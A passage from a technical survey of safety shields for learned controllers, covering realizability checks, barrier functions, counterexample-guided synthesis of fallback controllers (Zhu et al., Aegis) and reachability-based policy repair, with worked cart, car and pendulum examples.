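The environment now has three moves instead of infinitely many. The controller can win this finite game exactly when it can win the original one.

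The environment wins here by playing $x = 1$, which requires the next $y$ to be above 1, and then $x = 2$, which requires the same $y$ to be below 2. No integer satisfies both. If $y$ could be any real number, the controller could always answer 1.5 and never break the property, so the same formula can have a shield over the real numbers but not over the integers. Relaxing $y < x$ to $y \le x$ also lets the controller win over the integers, because it can then always answer 2.

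The solution of the finite game determines which comparisons should be true, but the robot needs a number. Rodríguez and Sánchez (2024), in *Adaptive Reactive Synthesis for LTL and LTLf Modulo Theories*, compute this number at runtime by querying a solver. Suppose the relaxed rule is in force, the previous $x$ was at least 2, the current $x$ is 10 and the policy proposes $y = 11$. The shield finds that $y \le x$ is false, selects a combination in which it is true, and queries the solver for a matching $y$, which can be any integer up to 10. Solving the game offline makes the runtime problem smaller, but a solver call at each consultation is still slow compared with running a small network.

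More recently, *SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) applied this kind of synthesis to bitvectors (fixed-length strings of zeros and ones) to shield a four-legged robot that follows language commands.

### Making sure that a safe action exists

A specification is realizable if the controller can satisfy it whatever the environment does. Realizability is stronger than satisfiability, which requires only that some sequence of events satisfies the specification. The integer example is satisfiable, because keeping $x$ at 5 and $y$ at 0 satisfies it. But it isn't realizable, because the environment can choose a different sequence.

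Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build this requirement into their definition of a shield for continuous states and actions. Their "proper shield" is a function $\zeta$ that takes the policy's action $a$, the current observation $o$ and the shield's memory $h$, and returns an action for which

$$\varphi(\zeta(a, o, h),\, o,\, h) \quad \text{holds for every } o \text{ and every } h.$$

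Before deployment, a solver checks whether such a function exists, treating $o$ and $h$ as the environment's choices and $a$ as the controller's. If the check fails, the designer has to change the specification, the dynamics or the range of possible inputs. If it succeeds, the shield always has at least one permitted action, provided the specification describes the system correctly.

The rule in Particle World is easy to satisfy, because an agent that stays put never steps further than the free space. Mapless Navigation, Corsi and colleagues' other task, is less simple. One of its rules classes an action as a violation if

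$$X[3] - 0.17 < Y[0] \cdot 0.015,$$

where $X[3]$ is the distance reading straight ahead and $Y[0]$ is the forward speed. At a distance of 0.16, the robot can obey this rule only with a speed of −0.67 or lower. A robot that can't reverse has no permitted action there. The designer could exclude such distances from the input range, but would then have to ensure that the robot never gets that close.

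A realizable formula may also fail to express what the designer wanted. Kim and colleagues illustrate their method with an agent that moves along a line from $x$ to $x + a$ and must never go below zero. They encode this requirement as "if $x < 1$, then $a$ must not be below −1", which they describe as highly simplified. This formula is realizable because the agent can always choose $a = 0$, but it also permits $a = -0.8$ at $x = 0.5$, which takes the agent to −0.3. The condition $x + a \ge 0$ would match the requirement exactly and is also realizable.

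### Explaining why no shield exists

When the check fails, a bare "unrealizable" is of little help to a designer with hundreds of formulas. The environment's winning strategy would show what went wrong, but it can be too large to read. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues therefore search for a short sequence of moves that defeats every possible shield. For two steps of the integer example, the query is

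$$\exists x_0, x_1\;\; \forall y_0, y_1:\; \neg(\varphi_0 \wedge \varphi_1),$$

where $\varphi_0$ and $\varphi_1$ are the property at each step. The solver finds no solution for a single step, and for two steps it returns $x_0 = 1$ and $x_1 = 2$. This is a counterexample to the specification, whereas a verifier's counterexample concerns a particular policy.

The sequence 1, 2 is an *unconditional* explanation because it works however the controller responds. In a *conditional* explanation, the environment has to react to the controller. In another example from the paper, the environment starts with $x = 7$. If the controller answers with a negative number, its next answer must be above 9, and the environment plays 10, which requires an answer below 10. If the controller answers with zero or more, its next answer must be at most 9, and the environment plays 18, which requires an answer above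 18. This conditional explanation takes two steps. The same specification also has an unconditional explanation that takes four, so a shorter explanation isn't always simpler.

Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues apply the idea to a drone in turbulent wind. In an unconditional explanation, the modelled wind is so strong that it pushes the drone into an obstacle whatever the drone does. In a conditional one, the wind pushes the drone in one direction, the drone recovers, and the wind then pushes it in the opposite direction. Real wind may not change so abruptly, so the designer could limit how fast the modelled wind changes direction. The specification might then become realizable, but the shield would protect the drone only in wind that stays within that limit.

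Unconditional explanations are much faster to find than conditional ones. On 16 variants of industrial specifications, the faster of the two methods searched 100 steps in 8 to 14 seconds, after a few seconds of preparation. The same method took between 341 and 5,343 seconds to search just 10 steps for conditional explanations, and half of the 20-step searches produced no result. Any explanation the search finds proves that no shield exists, but if an unconditional search finds nothing, the specification may still be unrealizable.

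### Barrier functions built from unsafe regions

Marzari and colleagues use a map of unsafe regions to shape the safety condition in their control barrier functions. Their correction layer evaluates this condition at every step, rather than using the map to decide when to check it.

If $h$ is the barrier function, which is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge, the layer allows only actions that satisfy

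$$\dot{h} + \alpha(h) \ge 0,$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. Far inside the safe set, $h$ may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and on the edge it may not fall at all. A robot that starts in the safe set and always satisfies the condition therefore can't leave it. Like realizability, the definition of a barrier function requires that a suitable action exists at every point of the safe set.

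For navigation, the function is

$$h = \lVert p - p_{\text{obs}} \rVert^2 - d_{\text{safe}}^2,$$

where $p$ is the robot's position, $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the obstacle's position and $d_{\text{safe}}$ is the required clearance. If a robot drives straight at an obstacle at distance $D$ with speed $v$, then $\dot{h} = -2Dv$. With $\alpha(h) = h$, the condition becomes

$$v \le \frac{D^2 - d_{\text{safe}}^2}{2D}.$$

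With a clearance of 0.5 metres, the robot may drive at up to 0.94 metres per second when it is 2 metres away, 0.38 at 1 metre and 0.09 at 0.6 metres, and it has to stop at 0.5 metres. The barrier condition slows the robot gradually, whereas a shield that only compares the next step with the free space would allow full speed until the last moment.

The correction layer adds a change in speed, $v^{\text{cbf}}$, and a change in turning rate, $\omega^{\text{cbf}}$, to the policy's action. It chooses the pair that minimises

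$$(v^{\text{cbf}})^2 + (\omega^{\text{cbf}})^2$$

among those that satisfy the barrier condition. If the policy's action already satisfies it, both changes are zero. If the policy asks for 0.5 metres per second at a distance of 1 metre, the layer subtracts 0.125. This is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that solvers can handle quickly. A low-level controller then converts the corrected speeds into motor commands.

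Marzari and colleagues tested the layer in simulations of a TurtleBot3 among indoor obstacles and a water-monitoring boat subject to drift and sensor noise. They trained policies with plain PPO, PPO with a small penalty for collisions, and a version with an explicit limit on collisions. Policies from all three still collided at the end of training. In evaluations over 100 trajectories, the layer eliminated the collisions and raised the success rate in every case, as it did on the real TurtleBot3.

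The derivation is weaker than these results. As printed, $d_{\text{safe}}$ is the larger of a fixed threshold and the squared distance between the robot and the centre of an unsafe area, so the required clearance would grow as the robot moves away from that area, which is probably unintended. The formula for $\dot{h}$ also treats $d_{\text{safe}}$ as a constant, although it depends on the robot's position. The correction formula includes a term for the turning rate, but turning has no immediate effect on position under the paper's equations of motion for the TurtleBot3. The collision-free runs are evidence that the implementation works in these settings, but they don't confirm that the barrier argument holds as written.

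### Safe actions that don't help with the task

Corsi and colleagues note that their shield doesn't necessarily select the best safe action. The safety property describes only collisions, so two safe actions satisfy it equally well even if only one leads to the target.

In the one-dimensional example, a shield that shortens unsafe steps as little as possible leaves the agent stuck. Starting 0.6 from the wall, the agent steps 0.4 and then 0.2, reaching the wall without breaking the rule. The policy then proposes a step of 0.1, and the shield cuts it to 0. The state hasn't changed, so the policy proposes the same step again, and the shield intervenes at every time step from then on.

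Repeated corrections of this kind might explain the high intervention rates in Particle World. The shield changed between 5.3% and 11% of the five agents' actions, although their collision rates without a shield were all below 1%. An unshielded agent can collide only once per run, because the collision ends the run. A shielded agent continues after each correction and may need another at every step if it keeps heading for the wall. Corsi and colleagues don't report how often the shielded agents reached the target, so it isn't clear whether any of them got stuck.

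Kim and colleagues' shield chooses the safe action closest to the one the policy proposed. This preserves the policy's behaviour where a small change is enough, such as a slightly lower speed. But the closest safe action can be a poor one. If the policy proposes moving a Particle World agent right by 0.044 and an obstacle is 0.03 away, the closest safe action is to move right by 0.03. If the target is behind the obstacle, the agent might only be able to reach it by going up.

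The policy's own preferences can help decide which safe action to take. In Cano and colleagues' simulations, the shield gives a simulated vehicle a list of safe actions, and the vehicle's control program picks one. Near an obstacle, the vehicle has to brake or steer away, and the program usually steers because this lets the vehicle keep its target speed. The shield still affects performance. When it also limited higher derivatives such as acceleration, vehicles drove more slowly and so finished their runs later.

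The agent can still get stuck when the policy chooses. Suppose the Particle World network's outputs are 0.8 for right, 0.3 for left, 0.2 for up and 0 for down, and the obstacle on the right is 0.03 away. Going right is unsafe, so the agent takes its second choice and moves left by 0.0165. The obstacle is now 0.0465 away, and if the outputs stay roughly the same, going right by 0.044 is safe again. The agent moves back and forth without going around the obstacle.

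Kim and colleagues address such loops by adding a rule that bars the agent from any region it visited in the previous $i$ steps. In their navigation task, the policy without a shield reached the target in 98.1% of runs and collided in 1.2%. They report that choosing the closest safe action and adding the loop rule kept the robot safe with little effect on its success rate.

The loop rule covers several steps, which makes realizability harder to check. If the specification can refer back to previous values without limit, the check may never finish. Kim and colleagues avoid this by calculating the next position from the current position and action, which requires deterministic dynamics for the relevant part of the state. The rule can also make a specification unrealizable. It requires any $i + 1$ consecutive positions to lie in different regions, so no shield can enforce it for $i = 10$ in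 an arena divided into ten regions.

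## Refining a fallback controller until no counterexample remains

A fallback controller has to be safe starting from every state in which it might take over. A short formula such as "brake in proportion to speed" is much easier to verify than a neural network, but the first formula a designer tries may fail. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) uses such failures to search for a better formula. A learner proposes a controller, and a verifier looks for a counterexample, which is a state from which that controller breaks the safety property. The learner uses each counterexample to improve the controller, and the loop repeats until the verifier finds no more.

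These counterexamples are failures of the candidate fallback controller, not of the neural policy, so they differ from the violating inputs used to map unsafe regions. When the loop ends, the designer has a proof about the fallback controller alone, and the network may be as unsafe as before. Whether the proof also covers a system that mostly follows the network depends on the rule for switching between the two. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) lists both a backup and a switching condition as requirements for runtime assurance.

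### One round of the loop

Consider a cart on a track with position $p$ and velocity $v$. At each time step, the position changes by $v$, and the controller changes the velocity by $u$:

$$p' = p + v, \qquad v' = v + u.$$

The cart starts with $p$ and $v$ each between −2 and 2. Its position must stay within ±5 and its velocity within ±3.

The learner first proposes $u = -p - 2v$, which brings the cart to rest at the centre in two steps but brakes too hard. The state (2, 2) is a counterexample because, at $p = 2$ and $v = 2$, the controller gives $u = -6$, so the velocity drops to −4 and breaks the limit.

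Suppose the learner now makes the controller gentler and proposes $u = -0.5p - 1.5v$. From (2, 2) the velocity becomes −2, and the position goes to 4, then 2, then 1. The verifier has to check all the other starting states too. Under this controller,

$$p' = p + v, \qquad v' = -0.5(p + v).$$

At the start, $p + v$ lies between −4 and 4. After one step, the position is therefore within ±4 and the velocity within ±2. Both halve at every later step, so no counterexample remains.

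In general, the designer wants a controller $P$ that satisfies

$$\exists P\; \forall x:\; \sigma(x, P),$$

where $\sigma(x, P)$ means that $P$ is safe from state $x$. CEGIS splits this into two easier problems. The learner only needs a $P$ that works on a finite list of states, and the verifier only needs to check one fixed $P$. *Automated Formal Synthesis of Digital Controllers for State-Space Physical Plants* (2017) uses this scheme for linear systems and adds each new counterexample to the list.

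If there are finitely many possible inputs, the loop must end, because every round adds a new one. *Sound and Automated Synthesis of Digital Stabilizing Controllers for Continuous Plants* (2016) gives this argument but notes that the number of rounds may be very large. The argument doesn't apply to a cart whose position can be any real number.

CEGIS comes from software synthesis, where a programmer writes a *sketch*, which is a program with blanks, and the loop fills in the blanks. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes its later use for controllers and safety certificates, and calls the pairing of an imprecise learner with a formal verifier unintuitive but surprisingly effective. The learner can be imprecise because the verifier checks everything it proposes. *BarrierBench* (2025) uses a language model as the learner, prompting it for a controller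 and a certificate of the controller's safety together.

### Adding a program for each uncovered state

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, use the loop to build shields for neural policies. Their sketch is a linear formula. For a pendulum with angle $\eta$ and angular velocity $\omega$, it is $\theta_1 \eta + \theta_2 \omega$. The learner searches for $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ by making small random changes to both and running the resulting programs in simulation. It moves towards values that make the program's actions more like the network's, with a large penalty for reaching an unsafe state. A fallback that resembles the network should need to interrupt it less often.

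The verifier then searches for a barrier certificate, a polynomial $E$ that meets three conditions:

1. $E(s) > 0$ in every unsafe state.
2. $E(s) \le 0$ in every initial state.
3. $E(s') \le E(s)$ whenever the program takes the system from $s$ to $s'$.

A system that starts at or below zero and never increases $E$ can't reach an unsafe state. The states with $E \le 0$ form an inductive invariant: once the system is inside, the program keeps it there indefinitely. (The sign is the reverse of the barrier functions in the previous section, which are positive inside the safe set.)

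A failed search for $E$ doesn't show that the program is unsafe, since a certificate might exist at a higher polynomial degree, for example. The verifier therefore has no violating state to return, so Zhu and colleagues use "counterexample" in a weaker sense, to mean an initial state from which they have not yet proved any program safe.

The loop picks an initial state that no stored invariant covers and tries to find a program that is safe from all initial states. If verification fails, it halves the size of the region around the chosen state and tries again with only the initial states in that region. Once verification succeeds, the loop stores the program with its invariant and looks for another uncovered initial state to start the next round.

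One of their examples is the Duffing oscillator, which has two state variables, $x$ and $y$. Initially $x$ lies within ±2.5 and $y$ within ±2, and both must stay within ±5. The loop first finds the program $0.39x - 1.41y$. With the published coefficients, its certificate is about 1,129 at the initial state (2.249, 2). This is positive, so the state lies outside the program's invariant. The loop then finds $0.88x - 2.34y$, whose certificate is about −164 at that state, so its invariant contains it. This second invariant misses the corner (−2.5, 2), but the first contains it, and together the two invariants cover every initial state.

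The finished fallback applies the program $0.39x - 1.41y$ wherever that program's invariant holds, and $0.88x - 2.34y$ in the rest of the covered region. Switching between them is safe because the second program keeps the system inside its own invariant until the system enters the first program's invariant, and the first program then keeps it there.

This loop may never finish, since the region around a difficult state can keep shrinking. It finished on all 15 of Zhu and colleagues' benchmarks, in 41 to 1,217 seconds, with one to four programs each. Two of those colleagues, Xiong and Jagannathan, later ran the tool on 20 linear benchmarks with random disturbances. *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiong and Jagannathan, 2021) reports that the tool found no verified controller within an hour on 13 of them.

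Xiong and Jagannathan instead generate a family of linear controllers without imitating the network, and switch between them at fixed times rather than according to the state. They compute which states the system can reach at each step and look for a sequence of controllers that keeps all of those states safe. This succeeded in about 49 minutes on average for a system with 896 state variables, made of 32 stacked copies of a helicopter model. Their soundness theorem covers a fixed number of steps, 500 or 1,000 in these experiments, whereas an inductive invariant guarantees safety for any number of steps.

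### A switching rule that preserves the proof

At runtime, Zhu and colleagues' shield uses a dynamics model to predict the state the network's action would lead to. If that state lies inside the invariant, the shield keeps the action. Otherwise, it executes the fallback's action.

For the cart with the controller $u = -0.5p - 1.5v$, one invariant is

$$|p| \le 5, \qquad |v| \le 3, \qquad |p + v| \le 5.$$

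Suppose the cart is at (2, 2) and the network proposes $u = 0$. The next state would be (4, 2), which respects both limits, but the position after that would be 6 whatever the controller did. The invariant excludes (4, 2) because $p + v = 6$, so the shield uses the fallback's $u = -4$, which leads to (4, −2). If the network instead proposes $u = -2$, the next state is (4, 0), and the shield allows the action even though the fallback would have braked harder.

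This rule extends the fallback's proof to the combined system. If the current state is inside the invariant, the next one is too, either because the shield has checked the network's action or because the fallback always keeps the system inside it. The argument holds for any network, but only if the model's predictions are right.

In one test, Zhu and colleagues tightened a pendulum's limits from 90° and 90°/s to 30° and 30°/s without retraining its network. The network broke the new limits in 41 of 1,000 runs. A shield for the new limits prevented all violations while replacing only 414 of 5 million actions.

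Other systems needed far more interventions than they had failures. In a platoon of eight cars, the network alone failed in 40 runs, but the shield intervened 1,080 times. After each correction the network output another unsafe action, so the shield kept intervening until the cars reached a state the network could handle. An 18-variable oscillator had 371 failures without the shield and 93,703 interventions with it, 74% of which prevented an unsafe action.

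Checking the invariant means evaluating a polynomial at every step. A higher-degree polynomial can describe a larger safe set, which leaves the network more freedom, but it takes longer to evaluate. In a self-driving benchmark, raising the degree from 4 to 8 reduced interventions by only 4%, but the added running time rose from 7% to 27%. With degree 2, the verifier found no invariant within two hours.

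### Aegis

Aegis is a later tool that avoids polynomials. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, a paper they revised in 2025, give its shields a very short form:

```
K = θ1·x1 + θ2·x2 + ... + θn·xn
if |c − K| > λ:
    return K
else:
    return c
```

Here $c$ is the network's command, $K$ is the fallback's command, and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the state variables. The shield keeps the network's command if it is within $\lambda$ of the fallback's, and otherwise replaces it. Aegis sets the coefficients $\theta$ and the threshold $\lambda$ by different methods.

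Aegis starts by approximating the system's dynamics with a linear model. It changes each state variable and the command slightly, one at a time, and measures how the system's rate of change responds. The results fill two matrices, $A$ and $B$, in

$$s_{t+1} = s_t + (A s_t + B c_t)\,\Delta t,$$

where $s_t$ is the state and $\Delta t$ is the length of a time step.

The first candidate controller comes from a standard method called the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which finds the linear controller with the lowest total penalty for large deviations from the desired state and large commands. This controller is usually stable, but the penalty doesn't include the safety limits, so the system may cross a limit on its way back to the desired state, as the cart did.

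### Maximal output admissible sets

For verification, Aegis computes the controller's maximal output admissible set. This is the set of all states from which the controller keeps the system within its limits forever:

$$X = \{\, s_0 : s_t \text{ is safe for every } t \ge 0 \,\}.$$

The definition refers to infinitely many time steps, but the algorithm can often stop after a few. For each safety limit, it solves a linear program to find the worst value that any safe state can lead to at the next step. If that value breaks the limit, the algorithm adds a constraint that excludes the states that lead to the violation, then checks one step further ahead. It stops when checking another step would exclude no more states.

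For the cart's first controller, $u = -p - 2v$, the next velocity is $-(p + v)$. Its magnitude can reach 8 within the limits, so the algorithm adds the constraint $|p + v| \le 3$. This excludes the state (2, 2), for example, where $p + v = 4$. After two steps the cart is at rest at the centre, so the algorithm has no more states to exclude.

For the gentler controller, the first check shows that the next position can reach 8, so the algorithm adds $|p + v| \le 5$. From the remaining states, the position after two steps is at most 2.5 and the velocity at most 1.25, so the computation stops. The result is the invariant from the cart example above. Since $|p + v|$ is at most 4 at the start, the invariant contains every initial state, and the controller passes.

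Initial states outside the set are Aegis's counterexamples. They are stronger evidence than the uncovered states in Zhu and colleagues' loop because the set is maximal, so a state outside it leads to a violation, at least in the linear model. In some cases the computation never terminates and Aegis can't produce a shield, but Shi and colleagues didn't encounter this in their experiments.

The method also requires the safe region to be convex, which means that a straight line between two safe states never leaves it. A limit on speed or angle satisfies this, but a room with an obstacle in the middle doesn't. Shi and colleagues say that Zhu and colleagues' method has the same restriction. This seems to be a misreading, because Zhu and colleagues rely on the set of possible certificates being convex, not the safe region, and one of Zhu and colleagues' tests adds an obstacle that a car has to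 avoid.

### Refining the coefficients

To improve the controller, Aegis simulates it from each counterexample. It compares slightly higher and slightly lower coefficients and moves towards those that earn more reward from the environment. This works only if the reward penalises unsafe states. Zhu and colleagues' learner imitates the network instead. Shi and colleagues avoid this because an unsafe network can be a bad example.

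They illustrate the loop with a pendulum that starts within ±20° and ±20°/s and has to stay within ±30° and ±30°/s. The LQR controller is

$$K = -1.90175022\,\eta + 0.99975035\,\omega.$$

Its admissible set excludes the corner state with $\eta$ = 20° and $\omega$ = 20°/s. After several rounds of refinement, Aegis arrives at

$$K = -1.91256926\,\eta + 0.98893131\,\omega.$$

Both coefficients have fallen by exactly 0.01081904. This matches the published pseudocode, which adds the same number to every coefficient of a controller with a single output. The search can therefore move only along one line in the space of controllers, and if every safe controller lies off that line, the loop won't find one. Shi and colleagues describe the algorithm as conditionally complete, meaning that it delivers a verified controller if the set is computable and the refinement converges.

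The printed numbers don't reproduce the safety proof. In Shi and colleagues' linear model of this pendulum, $\omega$ changes at the rate $\eta$. Starting from the corner state under the refined controller, $\omega$ passes 30°/s after about half a second. The paper may contain a misprint or use an unexplained scaling. The coefficients can still illustrate what the shield does at runtime.

### Choosing the threshold

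For this pendulum, Aegis sets $\lambda$ to 0.21988415. Suppose that $\eta = 0.2$ and $\omega = 0.1$, with angles in radians. The fallback's command is

$$K = -1.91256926 \cdot 0.2 + 0.98893131 \cdot 0.1 \approx -0.284.$$

The shield accepts any command between about −0.504 and −0.064:

| Network's command | Difference from $K$ | Executed command |
|---|---|---|
| −0.40 | 0.116 | −0.40 |
| −0.60 | 0.316 | −0.284 |
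| −0.05 | 0.234 | −0.284 |

This band has the same width in every state. The network may deviate from the fallback by 0.22 when the pendulum is upright, where there is plenty of room for error, and also when it is one degree from the limit.

A small $\lambda$ causes many needless interventions, while a large one lets unsafe commands through. To choose a value, Aegis runs the shielded system in simulation and minimises

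$$\log(V + 1) - \frac{V^*}{I + 1},$$

where $V$ is the number of safety violations, $I$ the number of interventions and $V^*$ the number of interventions that prevented a violation. Because each evaluation requires many simulated runs, Aegis uses Bayesian optimisation. This technique fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the most promising value to try next.

Under this formula, a threshold that allows a violation can score better than one that allows none. Suppose one threshold gives no violations, but only 5 of its 99 interventions are necessary. Its score is −0.05. If another threshold allows one violation and all 20 of its interventions are necessary, its score with the natural logarithm is $0.69 - 0.95 = -0.26$, which is better. A builder who wants no violations even in simulation would have to reject thresholds that allow them separately.

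### How the two shields compare

Shi and colleagues tested Aegis on eight simulated systems, including pendulums, a quadcopter, self-driving cars and a platoon of four cars. They ran each system for 1,000 episodes of 5,000 steps and compared Aegis with their own runs of Zhu and colleagues' tool. The averages over the eight systems were:

| | No shield | Zhu and colleagues | Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
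| Episodes with a violation | 7.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Time overhead | – | 2.76 s | 1.28 s |
| Memory overhead | – | 3.34 MB | 0.85 MB |
| Interventions per 1,000 episodes | – | 473 | 313 |
| Time to build the shield | – | 337 s | 112 s |

Aegis was faster and smaller on every system, as expected when a linear formula replaces degree-4 polynomials. The reduction in interventions was less uniform. Nearly two thirds of it came from one system, a pole balanced on a cart, where interventions fell from 1,941 to 1,133. They fell only from 50 to 45 for one of the pendulums and from 18 to 17 for the platoon.

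The linear controller is already safe, so the reason to use the network is performance, which Shi and colleagues measure by counting the steps a system takes to settle into a steady state. The network alone took 13.3 steps on average and the linear controller took 25.1. The network with its shield took 23.6, so the shield removed most of the network's advantage.

That is a surprisingly large slowdown for 313 interventions in 1,000 episodes. If the two measurements come from comparable runs, each intervention delayed the system by about 33 steps on average, more than twice the time the network needs to settle. Shi and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a general trade-off between safety and stability, but that doesn't explain why it is so large.

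### Proof for the fallback, measurement for the combination

Aegis proves that its linear controller is safe if that controller runs from an initial state onwards and the linear model is accurate. In the deployed system, the network is in control most of the time. It can take the system outside the admissible set, and the proof doesn't cover the linear controller taking over from there. The shield can't detect this because it compares two commands without checking which states they lead to.

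The evidence for the combined system is therefore the simulation result. Zero violations in 1,000 episodes is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true violation rate of up to about 0.3%. Shi and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times, and if every repetition had no violations, the bound falls to about 0.03%. This is good evidence for the tested networks and starting conditions, but it doesn't establish their claim that the systems don't violate their safety properties "at any time".

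They also tested Aegis with parts of the method removed. Without the counterexample loop, the shield fell back on the original LQR controller, and 4.3% of episodes were unsafe. With the refined controller but a random threshold, 11.7% were unsafe, more than the 7.9% without any shield.

Shi and colleagues explain that a random threshold can be too strict or too lenient. A lenient threshold can explain violations up to roughly the network's own rate, since an infinite threshold leaves the network unshielded. A threshold of zero always uses the linear controller, which should be safe if the model is accurate. Violations above the network's own rate therefore suggest that alternating between the two controllers can be more dangerous than using either alone. An inaccurate model is another possible cause, but Shi and colleagues measured an average prediction error of only $3.2 \cdot 10^{-8}$.

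A threshold can have a proof of its own. For the cart with $u = -0.5p - 1.5v$, let the network deviate from the fallback by any amount $d$ up to $\lambda$. Then

$$v' = -0.5(p + v) + d, \qquad p' + v' = 0.5(p + v) + d.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, if $p + v$ is within ±4, it stays there, because its size at the next step is at most 4/2 + 1 = 3. The position then stays within ±4 and the velocity within ±3, so the cart is safe with any network. With $\lambda = 1.5$, some networks could make the cart unsafe. From (−2, −2), the fallback's command is 4, the shield would accept 5.5, and the velocity would rise to 3.5. Tuning $\lambda$ by simulation could still settle on 1.5 if the network never chose such a command in the test runs.

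Another option is to combine the admissible set with Zhu and colleagues' switching rule. The shield would predict the next state and keep the network's command only if that state lies in the set. On the linear model, this would restore the proof for the whole system and require only a few linear inequalities instead of a polynomial. It can also be more permissive. When the cart is at rest at the centre, the threshold of 1 allows commands between −1 and 1, while the set allows commands between −3 and 3. The check takes more computation than Aegis's single comparison, especially if the set has many constraints.

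With such a rule, enlarging the fallback's certified set can give the network more freedom and reduce interventions. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (Chun, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a small set with a verified backup controller. It works backwards to find further states from which a controller can steer the system into that set in limited time, without breaking the safety or input limits. Under conditions that the paper derives, the larger set is also a valid backup set, with a controller that switches between the new part and the old.

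## Repairing failures that begin several steps before the violation

A fallback controller can prevent a collision only if it takes over while the collision is still avoidable. Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 5 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s². To stop, it needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{5^2}{2 \cdot 1} = 12.5 \text{ metres}.$$

At 10 metres from the wall, the car will therefore crash whatever the controller does. But it covers only 5 metres in the next second even without braking, so a shield that checks one second ahead finds no violation and leaves the policy's action alone. If the car brakes fully from then on, it is 5.5 metres from the wall after one second and 2 metres after two, and it hits the wall during the third second at about 2.2 m/s. The check first fails at 2 metres, when the shield has no safe action left to substitute.

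The decisive mistake can happen even earlier. At 5 m/s, the car can still stop when it is 17 metres from the wall. If the policy coasts for one more second, the car is 12 metres away and will hit the wall four seconds later even with full braking. A repair has to change the action at 17 metres, five seconds before the impact.

### Reachable sets and losing sets

The reachable set contains every state the system can reach from its permitted starting states under the policy. The losing set contains every state from which no available sequence of actions can prevent a violation. For the car, these are the states in which the distance to the wall is at most $v^2/2$, if touching the wall counts as a crash. The losing set is the complement of the winning region in the games that shield builders solve.

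Changing the policy can change the reachable set but not the losing set, which depends only on the dynamics and the available actions. Every run that ends in a violation enters the losing set at or before the violation. The last action before that entry is the latest one a repair can change to prevent the violation.

No algorithm can compute the exact set of reachable states for every system that combines continuous motion with discrete switching, so verifiers over-approximate it. They cover the starting states with boxes, compute for each box another box that contains every possible state one step later, and repeat this for many steps. They also enclose the states between steps, since a car could clip an obstacle and be clear of it by the next check. The policy is safe if none of these boxes touches an unsafe state. Otherwise, either the policy is unsafe or the boxes are too large.

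### Searching backwards for the last chance to act

In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) use a failed reachability analysis to decide which actions to change. They named their tool ReachECO after engineering change orders, which are small modifications to a finished circuit.

ReachECO works only on controllers that divide the state space into a finite grid of policy cells and take the same action everywhere in a cell. An ordinary neural network can output a slightly different action for every state in a box, so a verifier has to estimate the range of those actions. A policy cell has only one action, which the verifier can use exactly. The grid also keeps repairs local, because changing the action in one cell leaves the other cells unchanged, whereas changing one weight of an ordinary network can alter its output almost anywhere.

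The car can illustrate the procedure. It starts 22 metres from the wall at 5 m/s. Once per second, the policy chooses between coasting and braking. It coasts at distances of 10 metres or more and brakes when the car is closer. For simplicity, every box is a single state with its own policy cell:

| Time | Original policy | After the first repair | After the second repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 22 m, 5 m/s | 22 m, 5 m/s | 22 m, 5 m/s |
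| 1 s | 17 m, 5 m/s | 17 m, 5 m/s | 17 m, 5 m/s |
| 2 s | 12 m, 5 m/s | 12 m, 5 m/s | 12.5 m, 4 m/s |
| 3 s | 7 m, 5 m/s | 7.5 m, 4 m/s | 8.5 m, 4 m/s |
| 4 s | 2.5 m, 4 m/s | 4 m, 3 m/s | 5 m, 3 m/s |
| 5 s | crash | 1.5 m, 2 m/s | 2.5 m, 2 m/s |
| 6 s | | crash | 1 m, 1 m/s |
| 7 s | | | 0.5 m, stopped |

The forward analysis follows the original policy until a step fails at 2.5 metres, where braking takes the car into the wall. ReachECO turns the failing box $B$ into an obligation $(B, h)$, which requires $h$ safe steps from $B$. No action meets the first obligation, where $h$ is 1, so ReachECO moves back to the previous box and raises $h$ to 2, because the repaired run has to get past the point where the original one failed. The car cannot make two safe steps from that box, at 7 metres, either, so ReachECO moves back again and raises $h$ to 3. From 12 metres, the car can make three safe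 steps by braking each time, so ReachECO changes the action there from coasting to braking.

That repair only postpones the crash. When the forward analysis resumes, it fails again at 1.5 metres. The new obligation moves back through 4, 7.5 and 12 metres without success, then reaches 17 metres with $h = 5$. Braking there stops the car half a metre from the wall. The earlier change at 12 metres and 5 m/s no longer matters because the car never reaches that state. ReachECO removes such unused changes at the end.

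If ReachECO had started with the exact losing set, it would have found the mistake immediately. Coasting at 17 metres leads to 12 metres and 5 m/s, which is a losing state, so the step fails and an obligation with $h = 1$ is enough. ReachECO therefore keeps a list of losing states, which may initially contain only the unsafe states. It adds a box when every action it is allowed to try leads entirely into states already on the list. For a step from box $B$ with action $a$ to count as safe, two conditions must hold:

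$$\text{Tube}(B, a) \cap U = \emptyset \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Post}(B, a) \cap L = \emptyset.$$

Tube encloses the states during the step, and Post encloses the states at its end. $U$ is the unsafe set, and $L$ is the list of losing states. An incomplete list slows the computation but doesn't make the result unsafe, because the forward analysis still finds the violation later.

With real boxes, one action can lead to several boxes in different policy cells. To meet an obligation with $h = 2$, ReachECO must find an action $a_0$ such that every box it can lead to has a safe action of its own. Larger values of $h$ add more rounds of this search.

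### Combining the repairs

Each successful search produces a constraint that stores all the safe continuations it found. Keeping several options helps because one policy must satisfy the constraints from all the failures while assigning a single action to each cell. Kresse and colleagues use the constraint solver CP-SAT to look for a solution close to the original policy. If the solver hasn't found the best solution after 60 seconds, ReachECO accepts the best one found so far.

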